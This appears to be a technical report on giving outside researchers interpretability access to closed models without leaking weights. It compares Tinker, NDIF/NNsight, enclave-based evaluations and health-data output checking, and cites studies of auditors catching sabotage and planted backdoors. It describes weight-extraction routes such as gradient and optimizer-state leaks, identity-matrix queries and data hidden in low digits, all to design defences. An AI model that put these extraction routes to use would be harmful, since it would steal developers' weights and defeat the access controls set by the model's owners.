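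Redwood Research thinks that most machine-learning research at these companies could do without direct access to the weights of powerful models. Work on reinforcement learning, or on how training affects a model's personality, can be done through Tinker's calls. Much other work needs deeper access, but only to small or unfinished models. The main exception is interpretability. Redwood, which had early access to Tinker in return for bug reports, argues that removing most researchers' direct access would be worthwhile even if 10% still needed the weights, because a company could watch those few more closely. But at a facility whose visitors come mainly to study a model's internals, most of the work would still need direct access.

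### What can still go wrong

The server has to read whatever users send, and mistakes in the code that reads it can expose memory. For example, a token's number is also its row in the table of input weights. The hypothetical model has a vocabulary of 100,000, so if a request contained token 150,000, a kernel that didn't check the number would read past the end of the table into whatever data came next. Standard PyTorch code stops with an error, but Thinking Machines has written special kernels for adapters. A host that does the same has to check every number before it reaches those kernels. Tinker also accepts images and audio, and software that decodes such files has a long history of memory errors.

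This is still much easier than checking visitors' scripts. The code belongs to the host and stays the same between experiments, so the host can spend months testing it. The code is also a good candidate for the machine-checked proofs that AI models have begun to write.

Downloads are a bigger concern. Tinker users can download their adapters, which is useful for an open model. If the hypothetical model's trillion weights were all in 10,000 by 10,000 matrices, a rank-32 adapter covering every matrix would have 6.4 billion numbers and take up 12.8 GB at two bytes each. A single download would exceed the 10 GB a year that RAND's 1% rule would allow for all visitors together. An intruder who had taken over the server could also disguise a four-bit copy of the model as 40 ordinary adapters.

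A host of a closed model can refuse adapter downloads, since an adapter does nothing without the model it was trained on and its owner can still query the adapted model through the host. The host should also remove any call that exports a complete model in a standard format, because the export would merge the adapter into W and reveal W.

Refusing downloads also closes a less obvious leak, which comes from combining calls that are harmless separately. The argument is ordinary algebra and doesn't describe a published attack. When the training text is a single token, the gradient for A is

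(Bᵀδ)xᵀ,

where δ measures how the loss depends on the matrix's output. Every row of this gradient is a multiple of x, the activation vector entering the matrix. Thinking Machines includes the optimizer's full state in a training checkpoint, and for Adam, one of the optimizers it offers, that state contains a running average of recent gradients. Someone who trained on one-token texts and then downloaded the state could read off x, apart from its overall scale, although Tinker has no call for activations. Repeating this for neighbouring matrices would give the vectors on both sides of some weight matrices, and a thief can use such pairs to solve for the weights.

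The host needs to limit log-probabilities separately, because a Tinker user with a custom loss can request them for several chosen tokens at each position. Commercial providers withdrew this kind of access after the 2024 attack on the last layer. Users can also use sampled text for distillation, and a fixed set of calls does not prevent this. The host can at least see every request, and Thinking Machines gives administrators an audit log.

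### The argument over activation calls

Researchers who publicly discussed Redwood's post disagreed about whether a service like Tinker should add calls for reading and changing activations. Those in favour argued that interpretability now depends less on complicated changes to attention patterns and more on the vectors that pass between blocks. One participant estimated, without counting, that saving these vectors and adding to them, even at one layer, would cover a large majority of interpretability work on frontier models. Another suggested going through the main techniques to check.

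The sceptics objected that every new call makes the interface more complicated, and that calls may combine in ways that break its security. They also objected to the delay, because the model has to wait whenever the researcher's own computer changes an activation. Suppose the model takes 20 milliseconds per token and a message takes 50 milliseconds to go to the researcher and back. With one pause per token, generation takes 3.5 times as long, and other users whose requests are in the same batch have to wait as well.

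The delay objection applies only to changes that someone computes elsewhere during the run. A researcher who wants to steer the model can send the vector in advance, and the host can add it at the right layer. That takes 10,000 additions per token, whereas multiplying by a single matrix takes 100 million multiplications. Patching can work similarly if the host stores the activations and the researcher refers to them by name. Supporters also mentioned NNsight, a research tool that runs submitted interventions beside the model. One participant thought that submitted interventions could be made secure enough because they need only a few simple operations, but conceded that accepting them exposes far more to attack than accepting no code and might not be worth the risk.

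The objection about combinations is harder to answer. Suppose one call records the activations at any point and another overwrites them at any point. A visitor could overwrite the input of a matrix with the vector (1, 0, 0, …, 0) and record the output, which is the matrix's first column. Ten thousand such requests would copy the whole matrix exactly, without the rounding problems that come with natural text. Restricting both calls to points between blocks prevents this, just as it protects the weights when researchers export activations. A small set of activation calls therefore seems defensible if the host fixes the points in advance and reviews each new call together with the existing ones.

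A more cautious host could offer calls that act on features instead of raw vectors. It would train a sparse autoencoder once, and visitors could then raise or lower a feature by its number. No activations would need to leave the host, but visitors could study only the features that its autoencoder had found.

### The five experiments under Tinker

The second column of the table below covers Tinker's documented calls. The third adds one call that would train a linear probe. The researcher would send labelled texts and a layer number, and the host would collect the activations, train the probe and test it on texts not used in training.

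| Experiment | Tinker as it stands | With a fixed probe-training call |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Train a linear probe | No | Yes, for the kinds of probe the host offers |
| 2. Patch or steer activations | No | No |
| 3. Train a sparse autoencoder | No | No |
| 4. Search for inputs using gradients | Only by trial and error | Only by trial and error |
| 5. Inspect weight matrices | No | No |

Tinker doesn't currently support any of the five properly. It comes closest on the gradient search, because a researcher can use log-probabilities to score many candidate texts. But its gradients apply to the adapter, so they don't show which tokens to change. A researcher could also fine-tune the model to detect flattery, but this wouldn't replace a probe, because it shows what the model can learn rather than what its activations already contain.

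The probe call would send only the finished probe outside the host, or a single accuracy figure if the host keeps the probe and applies it to new texts on request. This call would suit a researcher with a clear question and a labelled dataset. Someone who wanted to combine several layers or try a new kind of classifier would have to ask the host to add another call.

Tinker's method for custom losses could make the probe call more flexible. The host would return one score per text, and the researcher's computer would send back a number gᵢ for each. The host would then change the probe in proportion to g₁h₁ + g₂h₂ + …, where hᵢ is the activation vector for text i. But a researcher who set g₁ to 1 and every other g to 0 would change the probe by a multiple of h₁. They could then recover h₁ by comparing the probe before and after the step. The host would therefore have to withhold the probe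 until training was over and the probe had passed the test on new texts.

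## The National Deep Inference Fabric: researchers' interventions on a shared model

The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a research service, lets researchers write their own interventions and runs them beside a model that many people share. Tinker users, by contrast, have to ask the host to add a call when they want a new kind of probe. Northeastern University developed NDIF with a supercomputing centre at the University of Illinois, and the US National Science Foundation funds it. Researchers write their experiments with NNsight, a Python library that also works with models on their own computers.

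According to NDIF's *The Fabric*, the service is free for researchers and teachers with an American affiliation or collaborator. It hosts only open-weight models. NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* lists Meta's Llama-3.1-405B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B among them. Academics can download such models but often lack the hardware to run the largest. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 184 papers on the internals of open models. The median newly released model was 2.7 times as large as the median model in the papers in 2019 and 2020, and 10.3 times as large by 2024.

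### One patching experiment from start to finish

One of the paper's examples is a small patching experiment on Llama-3.1-8B. The model reads two unfinished sentences, one about the city the Colosseum is in and one about the city the Louvre is in. The researcher copies an activation vector from the end of the word "Colosseum" to the matching place in the Louvre sentence. The model then completes the Louvre sentence with "Rome" instead of "Paris".

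The researcher's computer never needs the weights. NNsight downloads a skeleton of the model, which lists its parts and the size of each array. The researcher then writes the experiment inside a marked block of Python. In the 2024 design, this code doesn't calculate anything at first. Each reference to an activation produces a placeholder, and NNsight records what the researcher does with it:

1. Take the output of the sixth layer.
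2. Select the vector for "Colosseum".
3. Write it over the vector for "Louvre".
4. Let the model finish, and save its output.

This record is the intervention graph. The model's computation is also a graph, with values V and operations A. The researcher's steps add values V′ and operations A′, and two kinds of link join the graphs. A getter carries a value from the model to one of the researcher's operations (V to A′). A setter carries a result back into the model (V′ to A). The links must not form a loop, so an intervention can't depend on a value that the model computes only after the change.

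If the researcher sets remote=True, NNsight sends the graph to NDIF as JSON, a plain text format for data. The request waits in a queue until the model is free. A large model's weights are spread over many GPUs, so the server gathers the pieces of the activation, applies the researcher's steps, splits the result again and lets the model continue. The server deletes each intermediate value as soon as no later step needs it, and returns only the values the researcher marked with .save().

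Researchers can develop an experiment on a small model on their own computers and send the same code to a large one. NNsight can check the sizes of all the arrays before sending anything, which catches many mistakes without using NDIF's GPUs.

### Sharing one loaded model

On an ordinary computing cluster, each researcher gets whole machines for a time and has to load the model before starting. NDIF keeps the model loaded. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues timed a patching experiment on a batch of 32 short texts under both arrangements.

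| Model | Set-up on a cluster | Set-up through NDIF | One batch on a cluster | One batch through NDIF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.0 s | 0.5 s | 0.3 s | 1.0 s |
| OPT-66B | 23.7 s | 0.4 s | 1.9 s | 2.7 s |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 43.6 s | 0.7 s | 2.0 s | 2.4 s |

Each batch takes longer through NDIF because the request and the result have to cross a network. For short experiments, NDIF is still faster overall because it saves set-up time. A researcher would have to run about 114 batches with Llama-3.1-70B before the cluster became faster, or eight or nine with the 8B model.

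These times don't include waiting in a queue. In a separate test with up to 100 simulated users, the median response time rose roughly in proportion to the number of users, because the server ran requests one at a time. The team planned to combine several users' requests in a single run of the model.

The paper also has evidence on the delays that sceptics expected from activation calls in Tinker. The team compared NDIF with Petals, a system that spreads a model over many people's machines. In Petals, the researcher's computer has to receive the activation vectors, edit them and send them back. The two systems ran a model at about the same speed, but NDIF was much faster at patching activations because it made the changes on the server.

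Sharing one copy of a model saves more hardware as models grow. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues describe Garçon, Anthropic's internal tool, as letting researchers run arbitrary code on a model. They consider it unsafe for several people to share a model this way, so each Garçon user needs a separate copy. One copy of the hypothetical one-terabyte model takes up at least 13 GPUs, so 200 visitors working at the same time would need at least 2,600.

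NDIF's protections for shared models mainly keep one user's changes from affecting another's work. The server attaches an intervention for one run and then removes it, so the next user gets the original model. The paper states that users can't access the parameters directly and instead work with a copy. This protects the model from tampering, but a copy of the weights is as useful to a thief as the originals. On their project page, Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues list access to model parameters among NNsight's key features, which makes sense for open models.

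### What an allow-list has to exclude

A host with secret weights could use the recorded graph as a security measure, because the graph is only data. Each entry names an operation and its inputs. The server can check every name against an allow-list of permitted operations and reject the whole graph if one is missing. Leaving file-opening operations off the list prevents any graph from opening a file.

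Arbitrary Python is much harder to restrict because a program can import any installed library and, as the NeMo flaw showed, can easily get around a list of forbidden names.

NNsight's graph covers 217 basic PyTorch operations on tensors, which are arrays of numbers. PyTorch as a whole can do far more than arithmetic, so a host can't simply allow everything in it. The examples below come from PyTorch and Python in general and don't describe what NDIF accepts.

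| What to exclude | Example | What a visitor could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Files | torch.load, torch.save, torch.from_file | Read the weights from disk, or write them to a shared folder |
| Network connections | torch.hub, torch.distributed | Download code or send data to another machine |
| Imports and compiled code | torch.ops.load_library | Run any program inside the model's process |
| Looking up an object's contents by name | Python's getattr | Go from a permitted object to the model and its weights |
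| Direct access to parameters | .weight, state_dict | Copy the weights |

Some ordinary tensor operations are also risky when several people share a process. For example, torch.empty creates an array without clearing the memory first, so the array may contain numbers from another visitor's experiment. A host can replace torch.empty with a version that fills the array with zeros.

Combining several users in one run would create a similar problem. The server would give each user a slice of the batch, but a PyTorch slice normally shares memory with the whole batch, and the as_strided operation can read beyond the slice. The server would have to copy each user's slice to separate memory or leave as_strided off the list. Both problems follow from how PyTorch manages memory, and neither is a reported flaw in NDIF.

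### How permitted operations can read weights

If a graph can refer to the weights, limiting it to arithmetic does little to protect them. A visitor can select part of a matrix, round its values to four bits and save them. They can also scale the values down until they look like rounding error, add them to a harmless result, and subtract that result later on their own computer. Every operation in these graphs has a legitimate use, so checking the operations' names doesn't reveal the theft.

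Removing the weights from the list of permitted inputs is still not enough to protect them if a visitor can apply parts of the model to arbitrary numbers. NNsight supports this because researchers need it for a popular technique called the logit lens. They apply the model's last matrix to an activation from a middle layer, which shows what word the model would choose if it stopped there. NDIF's *nnsight* page for version 0.8.4 includes a short example.

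A visitor could supply the identity matrix I instead of an activation. It has ones on its diagonal and zeros everywhere else, so multiplying a matrix W by it gives

WI = W.

A single request could return all one billion weights of the hypothetical model's last matrix in a 2 GB file. The request would only need to create an array, apply part of the model to it and save the result. The attack works the same way through a pair of calls that read and overwrite activations at any point in the model, but it copies only one column per request.

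The host can prevent this by offering the logit lens as one narrow operation. It would accept an activation only from a permitted point between blocks and return, say, the ten most likely words. Researchers would lose the full list of scores, which some of them need.

### Limits on saved values

The .save() command keeps most intermediate values on the server, but researchers decide what to save. In the Colosseum experiment, the result of interest is one word, but the published code saves the score of every token in the vocabulary at every position in both sentences. Llama-3.1-8B has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so two ten-token sentences produce about 5 MB of scores at two bytes each. With an open model, this only makes the download slightly longer.

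The host of a closed model has to set its own limit on the data a job sends back, and that limit has to cover every way data can leave the server. One of these is NNsight's log command, which prints values while a long job is running. One of the paper's examples uses it to print the weights of a linear probe that the server is training. Error messages can also contain numbers from an array.

A per-request limit would not be enough on its own. If each request could return 20 KB, the size of one linear probe, a thief who could reach the weights would need 25 million requests for a four-bit copy, but a program can send them day and night. The host also has to limit the total data returned to all users, as with RAND's quotas.

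### From recorded graphs to ordinary Python

NNsight no longer works as the 2024 paper describes. In version 0.6.2, according to NDIF's *nnsight* page for that release, the library takes the researcher's code out of the marked block and runs it directly in a worker thread, a second sequence of instructions within the same process. When the code accesses an activation, the thread waits until the model has computed it and then receives the actual values. Version 0.8.4, released on 23 November 2026, also lets users write what NDIF calls "ordinary Python".

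Running code on actual activation values is more convenient for researchers because they can write an instruction such as "change this number only if it is above 3" as a normal Python "if". While NNsight is recording a graph, the activations do not exist yet, so the same instruction needs special treatment.

The change removes the main security advantage of the recorded graph. The argument from the Tinker debate that interventions need only a few simple operations applies to the earlier design but not to a server that runs ordinary Python, even if most researchers use only simple operations.

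The documentation for version 0.6 describes packing the researcher's local code for remote experiments with cloudpickle, a tool that extends Python's pickle format to whole functions. Using pickle is not in itself a flaw in a service designed to run researchers' Python, although Wiz's attack on Hugging Face began with a pickle file. The service's security depends on which process unpacks the code and what that process can access.

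According to NDIF's page for the server software, the server runs code that users submit and treats each request as either trusted or untrusted. Trusted code runs inside the model's process. Each untrusted request runs in a new, separate process, but only if the installation uses a sandboxed mode. A ready-made set of containers turns this mode on, but the published container image and an installation from source code do not.

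The server also has no authentication by default, and it then treats any request that doesn't specify its own access tags as trusted. These defaults are reasonable for a laboratory whose own staff use open models. The public service requires an account, so it presumably has stricter settings. However, an organization hosting closed weights that installed the server from source and kept the defaults would run visitors' code in the same process as the weights. Experiments would work normally either way, so their results wouldn't reveal the mistake.

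The sandboxed mode is closer to what a closed model needs. It runs each request in a new process, which prevents one visitor's code from remaining in the process to read the next visitor's data. A separate process is a weak boundary on its own, so a host would want to run it inside a virtual machine without a network connection.

The host would still need an allow-list for the requests that the visitor's process sends to the model's process. The visitor's code has to request activations and send back changes. If it can also ask the model's process to apply the last matrix to an array, it can send the identity matrix and get that matrix's weights back without escaping the sandbox. This allow-list could be much shorter than one for a whole experiment, because the visitor's process can do its own arithmetic.

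No one appears to have published an attempt to break out of NDIF's sandboxed mode or to extract weights through it. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues tested speed and load, not resistance to attack. NDIF's users have little reason to steal weights that Meta and OpenAI already let them download, so even a long period without a theft would be almost no evidence of how well the system would protect a closed model.

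A host could get better evidence about whether visiting researchers' code can steal weights by loading a model with random weights and paying outsiders to extract one of its matrices. The weights would be worthless, and nobody could guess the right numbers. This would test both the sandbox and the permitted operations.

### What NDIF's designers propose for closed models

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues acknowledge that NDIF gives no access to models such as GPT-4 or Claude. They consider it technically feasible for companies to use the same system while keeping their weights secret, and encourage them to do so. David Bau, one of NDIF's designers, explains how this might work in *Creating a Resilient AI Ecosystem with NDIF and NNsight* (2024).

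Bau proposes a middle way between closed and open models, in which a network of hosts would give researchers deep access without giving them the weights. Some hosts would specialise in protecting closed models. Others would be neutral organisations that do not compete with the model's developer or with the companies that adapt the model. Contracts would forbid users to extract weights.

The main technical protection would be a limit on outgoing bandwidth. Bau argues that researchers can do all their legitimate work on the server and need to download very little. The host can therefore set the limit so low that stealing a very large model would take up all users' bandwidth for months or years, which an attentive host would notice.

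If the limit is set so that a four-bit copy of the hypothetical model takes one year to download, all users together can receive 500 GB a year, or about 16 KB per second. Divided equally among 200 researchers, this is just under 7 MB a day each. A researcher could download more than 300 linear probes a day, but one sparse autoencoder would use up two and a half years of their share. This limit is still 50 times as high as RAND's suggestion of 1% of the model per year.

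Bau's argument about detection depends on the thief being in a hurry. Someone who used only a tenth of the bandwidth would be much harder to notice, but would need ten years, by which time the model would probably be worth little. The bandwidth limit is thus more useful for slowing theft than for catching the thief, and it doesn't protect small secrets such as passwords or another visitor's data.

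A closed host would also have to decide how much of the architecture to reveal, since NNsight's skeleton contains the names and sizes of the model's parts. If visitors can intervene only between blocks, the skeleton would have to contain little more than the number of blocks and the model's width, which saved activations reveal anyway.

### The five experiments on NDIF

The table compares NDIF's current approach with a stricter, hypothetical version for closed weights. The stricter version would accept only recorded graphs, check each operation against an allow-list, permit interventions only between blocks, and limit the total size of saved values.

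| Experiment | NDIF with open models | Stricter version for closed weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Train a linear probe | Yes | Yes; the server trains the probe and returns 20 KB |
| 2. Patch or steer activations | Yes | Yes, between blocks |
| 3. Train a sparse autoencoder | Possible, but a long job on a shared model | Yes, if the host provides separate GPUs and keeps the result |
| 4. Search for inputs using gradients | Yes | Yes, with a special operation for ranking tokens |
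| 5. Inspect weight matrices | Yes | Only through summaries that the host offers |

Linear probes and patching suit this design best. The researcher can choose the texts, layers, type of classifier and measure of success without asking the host to add a new call. To study attention patterns inside a block, the researcher would need access to more points, and the host would have to check each one for pairs of values that reveal a weight matrix.

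Training the autoencoder is a poor fit for a shared model, although NNsight can run training loops on the server. If the server handles one request at a time, a long training job keeps everyone else waiting. The host could instead run the 500 million tokens through the model once, keep the activations in its own storage and let the researcher train on a separate GPU. The finished autoencoder could stay in the host's storage too, and researchers could refer to it by name in later experiments.

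To choose a replacement token, the gradient search usually multiplies the gradient by the table of input weights, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score. A visitor who saved 10,000 different gradients and all the scores for each could solve for the table. The host could instead combine the multiplication and the ranking in one operation that returns only the best few tokens, and the search would work as before.

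Weight inspection would change the most. The host could add an operation that returns a matrix's singular values, but it would help only researchers who already know they want singular values. A researcher with a new idea for reading the weights would have to persuade the host to write and review another operation.

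## People who approve code and results: an AI evaluation trial and health-data platforms

A host can accept any program, rather than choosing the permitted operations in advance, and have someone read either the code before it runs or the results before they leave. In 2024 three organisations tried the first approach on an AI model. OpenSAFELY, a British platform for research on patients' health records, uses the second.

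### The trial by OpenMined, AISI and Anthropic

The nonprofit OpenMined develops PySyft, open-source software that lets researchers analyse data they are not allowed to see. Its partners in the trial were Anthropic and AISI, then called the UK AI Safety Institute. An AI company wants to hide its weights, while a government tester wants to hide its questions because the company could train a model to answer them and because questions about biological weapons may themselves be dangerous.

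The trial used public stand-ins for a secret model and a secret dataset. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that the model was GPT-2, which anyone can download, and the dataset was five rows of CAMEL-bio, a collection of biology questions and answers.

| Item | Who supplied it | What the other side could see |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Anthropic | A mock version |
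| Biology dataset | AISI | A mock version |
| Evaluation code | AISI | All of it |
| Model architecture | Anthropic | All of it |

The mock versions had invented contents in the same format as the real material. The researcher wrote the evaluation in Python against these versions and could import any package. The researcher then submitted the code with rules about its inputs, its output and the conditions for running it. Staff at both organisations read the code and signed everything that would run, without seeing each other's secrets.

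The approved code ran in a trusted execution environment, or enclave, on a machine in Microsoft's cloud with an NVIDIA H100 GPU. Before sending anything, each side could check a signed hardware report of the software inside. Beers and Toner (2025) report in *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* that the enclave also produced certificates proving that it ran only the code both sides had approved. The enclave sent the result to the researcher, deleted everything else and shut down.

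Beers and Toner put the running time at under two hours once the model and dataset were in place. Trask and colleagues' own report gives a more precise figure of 28 minutes and 3 seconds for writing, approving and running the evaluation with everyone on one call. Moving the data, running the code and returning the result took only 1 minute and 11 seconds of that. People accounted for the other 96% or so, even though the program was short and no one had reason to suspect it. Nobody submitted hostile code, so the trial didn't test whether the reviewers would have noticed it.

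The partners ran one evaluation they had agreed on. A scientist exploring a model's internals often can't describe the second experiment until the first has finished, and under this arrangement each new experiment would need both organisations' approval again. Trask and colleagues leave shortening the half-hour approval process to future research.

A frontier model would also need many enclave GPUs working together. Someone would have to schedule the work, track its progress and agree on who pays. The timing of messages between the GPUs could reveal details of the model. The host would also need to hide the architecture from the researcher, and Trask and colleagues suggest using NNsight, the library behind NDIF, to do this. Beers and Toner think the basic research problems are solved and only engineering remains. That seems optimistic, because Trask and colleagues list leaks between GPUs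 as a problem that still needs research.

### A second pilot with a secret model

The nonprofit OpenMined acknowledges in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* that the 2024 trial missed its central goal because neither side had a real secret at stake. A later pilot involved real secrets on both sides. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) announced in August, in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, that outside evaluators had tested one of Google's Gemini Flash Lite models without seeing its weights, and that Google had not seen their questions. The evaluators were Singapore's AI Safety Institute and AVERI, a nonprofit research institute that used unpublished questions from the benchmark organisation MLCommons.

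Both sides again had to approve the code, but this time they could hide parts of it. According to *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026), a hidden part may call only functions on an allow-list, none of which can send data out of the enclave. Google's model depended on proprietary functions that would have taken too much work to replace, so some of its code was neither inspected nor restricted to the allow-list. Google's own services also checked the hardware's report. AVERI knew about the uninspected code and accepted the arrangement.

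These gaps mainly endangered the evaluators' questions, because Google wrote the uninspected code and already had the weights. A research host has to protect its weights from code that visitors write. If visitors could hide parts of their programs, blocking network functions would not protect the weights, because ordinary arithmetic can copy them into the result. The pilot's design also calls for excluding functions that would reveal the model, but those functions are hard to list, as NNsight's operations show.

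The pilot used a single H100 with 80 GB of memory, while the hypothetical one-terabyte model would need at least thirteen. Trask and colleagues say the next step is to spread the work over many machines. They also conclude that the main obstacles are now legal agreements and code review rather than computing speed.

Approval also gives the host a veto over the research question. Beers and Toner describe an earlier project in which the French video company Dailymotion let outsiders study its recommendations. The researchers used mock data to write code that tested whether the company's algorithm favoured suggestive videos. Dailymotion read the proposal and let the code run, and the researchers found that the algorithm did not disproportionately favour such videos. The company could have refused if it had expected a worse answer. The owner could refuse any question in OpenMined's deployments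 up to then, and Beers and Toner suggest that legislation could require companies to allow important research. Without a new law, a research facility could limit the problem by allowing reviewers to refuse code only for stated security reasons and letting researchers appeal to someone outside the company.

### How OpenSAFELY checks results

Researchers who use OpenSAFELY never work directly with patients' records. They develop their code on randomly generated dummy data, and the platform then runs the finished code on the real records, according to the Bennett Institute (2025), the Oxford group behind the platform. The records stay in a secure data centre, and only summaries such as tables and graphs may leave it.

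A summary can still identify someone. If a table shows one patient with a rare disease in a small town, a neighbour may know who it is. Researchers therefore have to remove counts of seven or fewer and round the rest.

According to the Bennett Institute's *Output checking helps to keep private data safe* (2025), the researcher then views the results inside the secure environment, checks them and fills in a form explaining each file. Two trained output checkers examine each file and can approve it, ask for changes or reject it. The platform releases the results only when both have approved them. The checkers are experienced data scientists who have passed an exam in output checking, and they don't have access to the raw records either.

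The Bennett Institute's *Running the OpenSAFELY Output Checking Service* (2023) gives unusually detailed figures.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Requests, July 2021 to October 2022 | 447 |
| Monthly requests | From under 10 in 2021 to over 40 by late 2022 |
| Median files per request | 5 |
| Median requests per project | 2 |
| Answered within two days | 49% |
| Answered within seven days | 91% |
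| Reviews taking under 10 minutes | About 55% |
| Reviews taking under 30 minutes | About 95% |

The last two rows come from 75 requests for which checkers recorded their time. Reviews lasting 30 to 40 minutes were few but accounted for just over 30% of the total time. The waiting times cover only the first response, so a researcher who has to correct a file waits again. The platform now aims to respond within five working days, according to OpenSAFELY's *Review process for release requests*.

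That guide also lists the causes of rejection. Unrounded counts account for about 30%, poor explanations for 25% and small counts that the researcher should have removed for 20%. Missing underlying data and unsupported file types account for about 10% each. The guide doesn't give the overall rejection rate or how often checkers approve something unsafe. Unsafe approvals would be hard to count, because nobody may notice when a released table identifies a patient.

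Checking works at this scale partly because OpenSAFELY discourages frequent releases. Its *Requesting release of research outputs* tells researchers to request mainly final results for publication, plus a few they need for discussions with outside collaborators.

### SACRO: checking tables automatically

At least half of OpenSAFELY's rejections involve rules about counts that a program could check. The SACRO software checks such rules for British data services. *Semi-Automated Checking of Research Outputs (SACRO)*, by Smith, Albashir and colleagues, reports that when the project ended, services were only starting to try the software, and checking at busier services could still take over ten days. Machine-learning results typically took longer.

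The researcher replaces an ordinary command with SACRO's version, such as Python's pd.crosstab, which makes a table, with acro.crosstab. The new command makes the same table, checks it against the service's rules and immediately warns the researcher if a group is too small. It can also blank out the unsafe cells and recalculate the totals. Staff later see the table in a viewer that marks the problems and shows any comments or requests for an exception, and they make the final decision.

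SACRO can cover many kinds of statistics because it sorts results by how they could identify someone. A pie chart and a table of counts carry the same risk, so one rule covers both. A model host could similarly set one rule for scores, one for generated text and another for trained classifiers.

Grampian Data Safe Haven, a Scottish service, ran SACRO on files from past projects and found that it spotted problems as accurately as a human checker. This is encouraging, but Smith and colleagues report no counts, and applying a known rule to a table is much easier than looking for hidden weights.

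SACRO also has tools for when a researcher wants to take home a trained machine-learning model, which is the situation closest to a model host's. They run automated attacks on the model to measure how much it reveals about its training data, then write a risk report for staff. Smith and colleagues considered the results good enough to guide decisions about models built from decision trees, but not yet about more complex ones. A model host would need different tests for a linear probe or sparse autoencoder, because it would be checking whether they contain another model's weights.

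Two results that are each safe alone can also be unsafe together. Suppose one table shows 112 patients with a disease in a region, and another shows 111 after leaving out one village. Subtracting one count from the other reveals that one person in the village has the disease. *A multi-language toolkit for the semi-automated checking of research outputs* (2022) says that the software did not check for this, and Smith and colleagues later called the problem a major headache with no satisfactory solution. Model hosts have the same difficulty when two visitors export the activations on either side of a weight matrix, since each file looks harmless on its own.

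SACRO has so far changed researchers' work more than checkers' work. Green, in *Testing SACRO in the wild*, reports that data services and researchers have begun to try it in their own work and have run into outdated software and commands that SACRO doesn't recognise. UK Data Service's *SOCRATES* describes a pilot, planned for August 2025 to October 2026, to test whether such tools make checking more efficient without weakening security. When the service published that description, its staff were still checking all results from its secure laboratory by hand.

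### Where the comparison with health data fails

A trained person can read a table of patient counts and see which cells break a rule. Reading the numbers in a linear probe or sparse autoencoder wouldn't help, because an individual number doesn't show whether it came from a legitimate calculation or from a weight matrix. It would also be slow. At one number per second, the 10,000 numbers in a linear probe for the hypothetical model would take almost three hours to read, and the sparse autoencoder's 3.2 billion would take a century.

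OpenSAFELY's checkers mainly look for honest mistakes. Their rules work because such mistakes, like a count the researcher forgot to round, are visible in the file. A thief would try to make the file look normal, for example by hiding data in the last digits of ordinary results, and two careful checkers could both approve it.

Much health research uses standard statistics, and a team can settle its analysis before running it on real records, whereas someone studying a model's internals may change the layer, the text or the measure of success several times in an afternoon. Half of OpenSAFELY's requests took more than two days to answer. If every revision took two days, a researcher used to making five a day would make a tenth as many.

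In one respect, a model host has an easier job than a health-data platform. The health platform has to make sure every cell in a table is safe to release, because a single number can expose a patient. A thief needs hundreds of gigabytes to copy the hypothetical model, so the host can tolerate small leaks of weights if it limits the total. Its human checkers can therefore leave small files to automatic rules and concentrate on large or unusual ones.

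### How well reviewers find hidden flaws

Approving code before it runs is useful only if reviewers notice hostile code. Older experiments with ordinary software had mixed results. In *Less is More* (2022), 92 of 150 participants found at least one of two vulnerabilities planted in a piece of code. Telling participants to look for security problems helped, but also giving them a security checklist did not help further. In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (2021), 41% of participants missed the vulnerability, and some who missed it at first found it after a warning that it was there.

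People did much worse when an expert was trying to deceive them. Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, asked 25 people to examine research projects, about half of which a colleague had deliberately corrupted. The auditors had 90 minutes per project and could use AI and run experiments. They fully identified 17% of the hidden flaws. When a random audit of a corrupted project was paired with a random audit of an honest one, the corrupted project had the higher suspicion score only 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

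Claude Fable 5.1, working alone, fully identified 32% of the flaws and scored 73% on the same comparison. One person created all the corrupted projects, so another saboteur's work might have been easier or harder to detect. The flaws also led to false scientific conclusions rather than theft. A security reviewer only has to judge whether the program could copy weights, not whether the research is any good.

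AI reviewers can do far better on narrow questions. In Yang, Lee and colleagues' *CyberDual* (2026), three AI reviewers caught between 85% and 91% of 1,088 security flaws that other AI systems had planted in widely used software.

Dong (2026), in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, measured how well an AI reviewer catches ordinary mistakes. The programs had already passed some tests, so the easiest mistakes were gone. After eight separate readings, the reviewer caught 30% of the faulty programs and wrongly flagged 16% of the correct ones. Combining twenty readings by three groups of models raised these rates to 48% and 36%.

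Dong also compared AI review with fixed automatic checks on scientific reports. An automatic check that traced each number to its source caught all 49 reports that disagreed with their own records. It caught none of the 25 reports where someone had put the same errors in the records, while the AI reviewer flagged 23 of those. A host could use a fixed check to enforce limits on file size and type, and an AI reviewer to look for code whose purpose doesn't match the researcher's description.

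Compiled programs are harder to review because they are in machine code rather than readable source code. Quesma's *Can AI find backdoors in raw machine code?* reports that Claude Opus 4.6, an older model, scored 49% at finding back doors in such programs. A host that relies on reviewers should therefore ask for the source code of a custom GPU kernel and compile it itself.

Reviewers who read only a visitor's script would also miss a compromised package that the script imports. They can't read every package for every submission, so the host has to approve a fixed set of package versions separately and let submissions use only those.

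### The cost of reading every revision

Suppose 200 visiting researchers each submit five revisions a day and a reviewer needs 15 minutes for each:

200 × 5 × 15 minutes = 15,000 minutes, or 250 hours a day.

The facility would receive 1,000 submissions a day. If one person can read code attentively for six hours a day, the host needs 42 reviewers. Requiring two reviewers, as OpenSAFELY does, doubles that to 84. OpenSAFELY's 447 requests in sixteen months are fewer than the facility would receive in half a day.

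Fifteen minutes per submission may also be too little. It is within the usual range for reviewing OpenSAFELY's tables, but Shenoy and colleagues' auditors missed most flaws in 90 minutes. At 90 minutes per submission, reviewing would take a total of 1,500 hours a day.

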